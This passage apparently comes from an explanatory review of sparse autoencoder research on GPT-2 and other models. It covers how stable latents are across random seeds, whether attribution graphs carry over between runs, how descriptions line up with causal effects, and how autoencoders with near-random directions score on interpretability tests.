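Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

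As a group, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably but found different directions within the plane on each run. Many sets of directions describe activity in a plane about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set the autoencoder finds. In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, so its recurrence is a less specific finding than the recurrence of a single direction.

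The same thing happens when researchers use latents to map a computation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to reconstruct one run's graph of influences between latents from another run's latents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, replacing each latent with its single best match scored 0.22, and replacing it with a combination of latents scored 0.57.

These results undermine the claim that a latent is *the* thing the network represents, but not every claim about latents. A direction can carry information about Einstein, and adding it can make the model write about Einstein, even if another dictionary divides the same activity differently. The claim that the network represents Einstein as a single unit requires evidence that the latent recurs with other starting weights and with other dictionary sizes. Recurrence across Gerasimov and colleagues' 96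 runs shows only the first, because every dictionary had 16,384 entries.

### Where description, activation and intervention agree

The stable latents are also the best evidence for the method. In an automated test of how well a latent's description predicts when it fires, 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones got a perfect score. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad topics, while those of unstable latents tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

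Stable latents also had a larger effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of latents from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing stable latents worsened prediction far more, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so frequency does not explain the difference. This is evidence that description and causal importance can coincide, though only for groups of latents. Like DeepMind's deletions, the test averages the harm over all text, so it doesn't show that removing a latent described as "legal phrases" worsens prediction on legal text in particular.

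Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a more specific agreement between selectivity and causal importance. In each of three models, they ranked latents by how much more active they were when the model used the vocabulary it typically used to describe itself, such as words about mind and philosophy. Suppressing a top latent cut the use of that vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's share of the total activation and found that latents with the largest shares were less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of other latents. This does not necessarily contradict the findings about stable latents, because a latent can have a large share of the activation without having a large effect on the output. But researchers usually give every latent equal weight when they average description scores, which hides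 the lower interpretability of the most active latents.

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much these successes depend on the autoencoder finding the right directions. They trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting points. Descriptions of these latents predicted their firing with an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. Single latents identified concepts such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72.

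The restricted autoencoders also passed a test that combines causal effect with content. The researchers replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

An angle of 37 degrees leaves a good deal of room for learning, so these directions were only partly random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 and reconstruction got worse, so training the directions does help. But the editing test involves selecting a whole set of latents to replace, and with tens of thousands available, a suitable set may exist even if the network uses few of the individual directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism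 of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.
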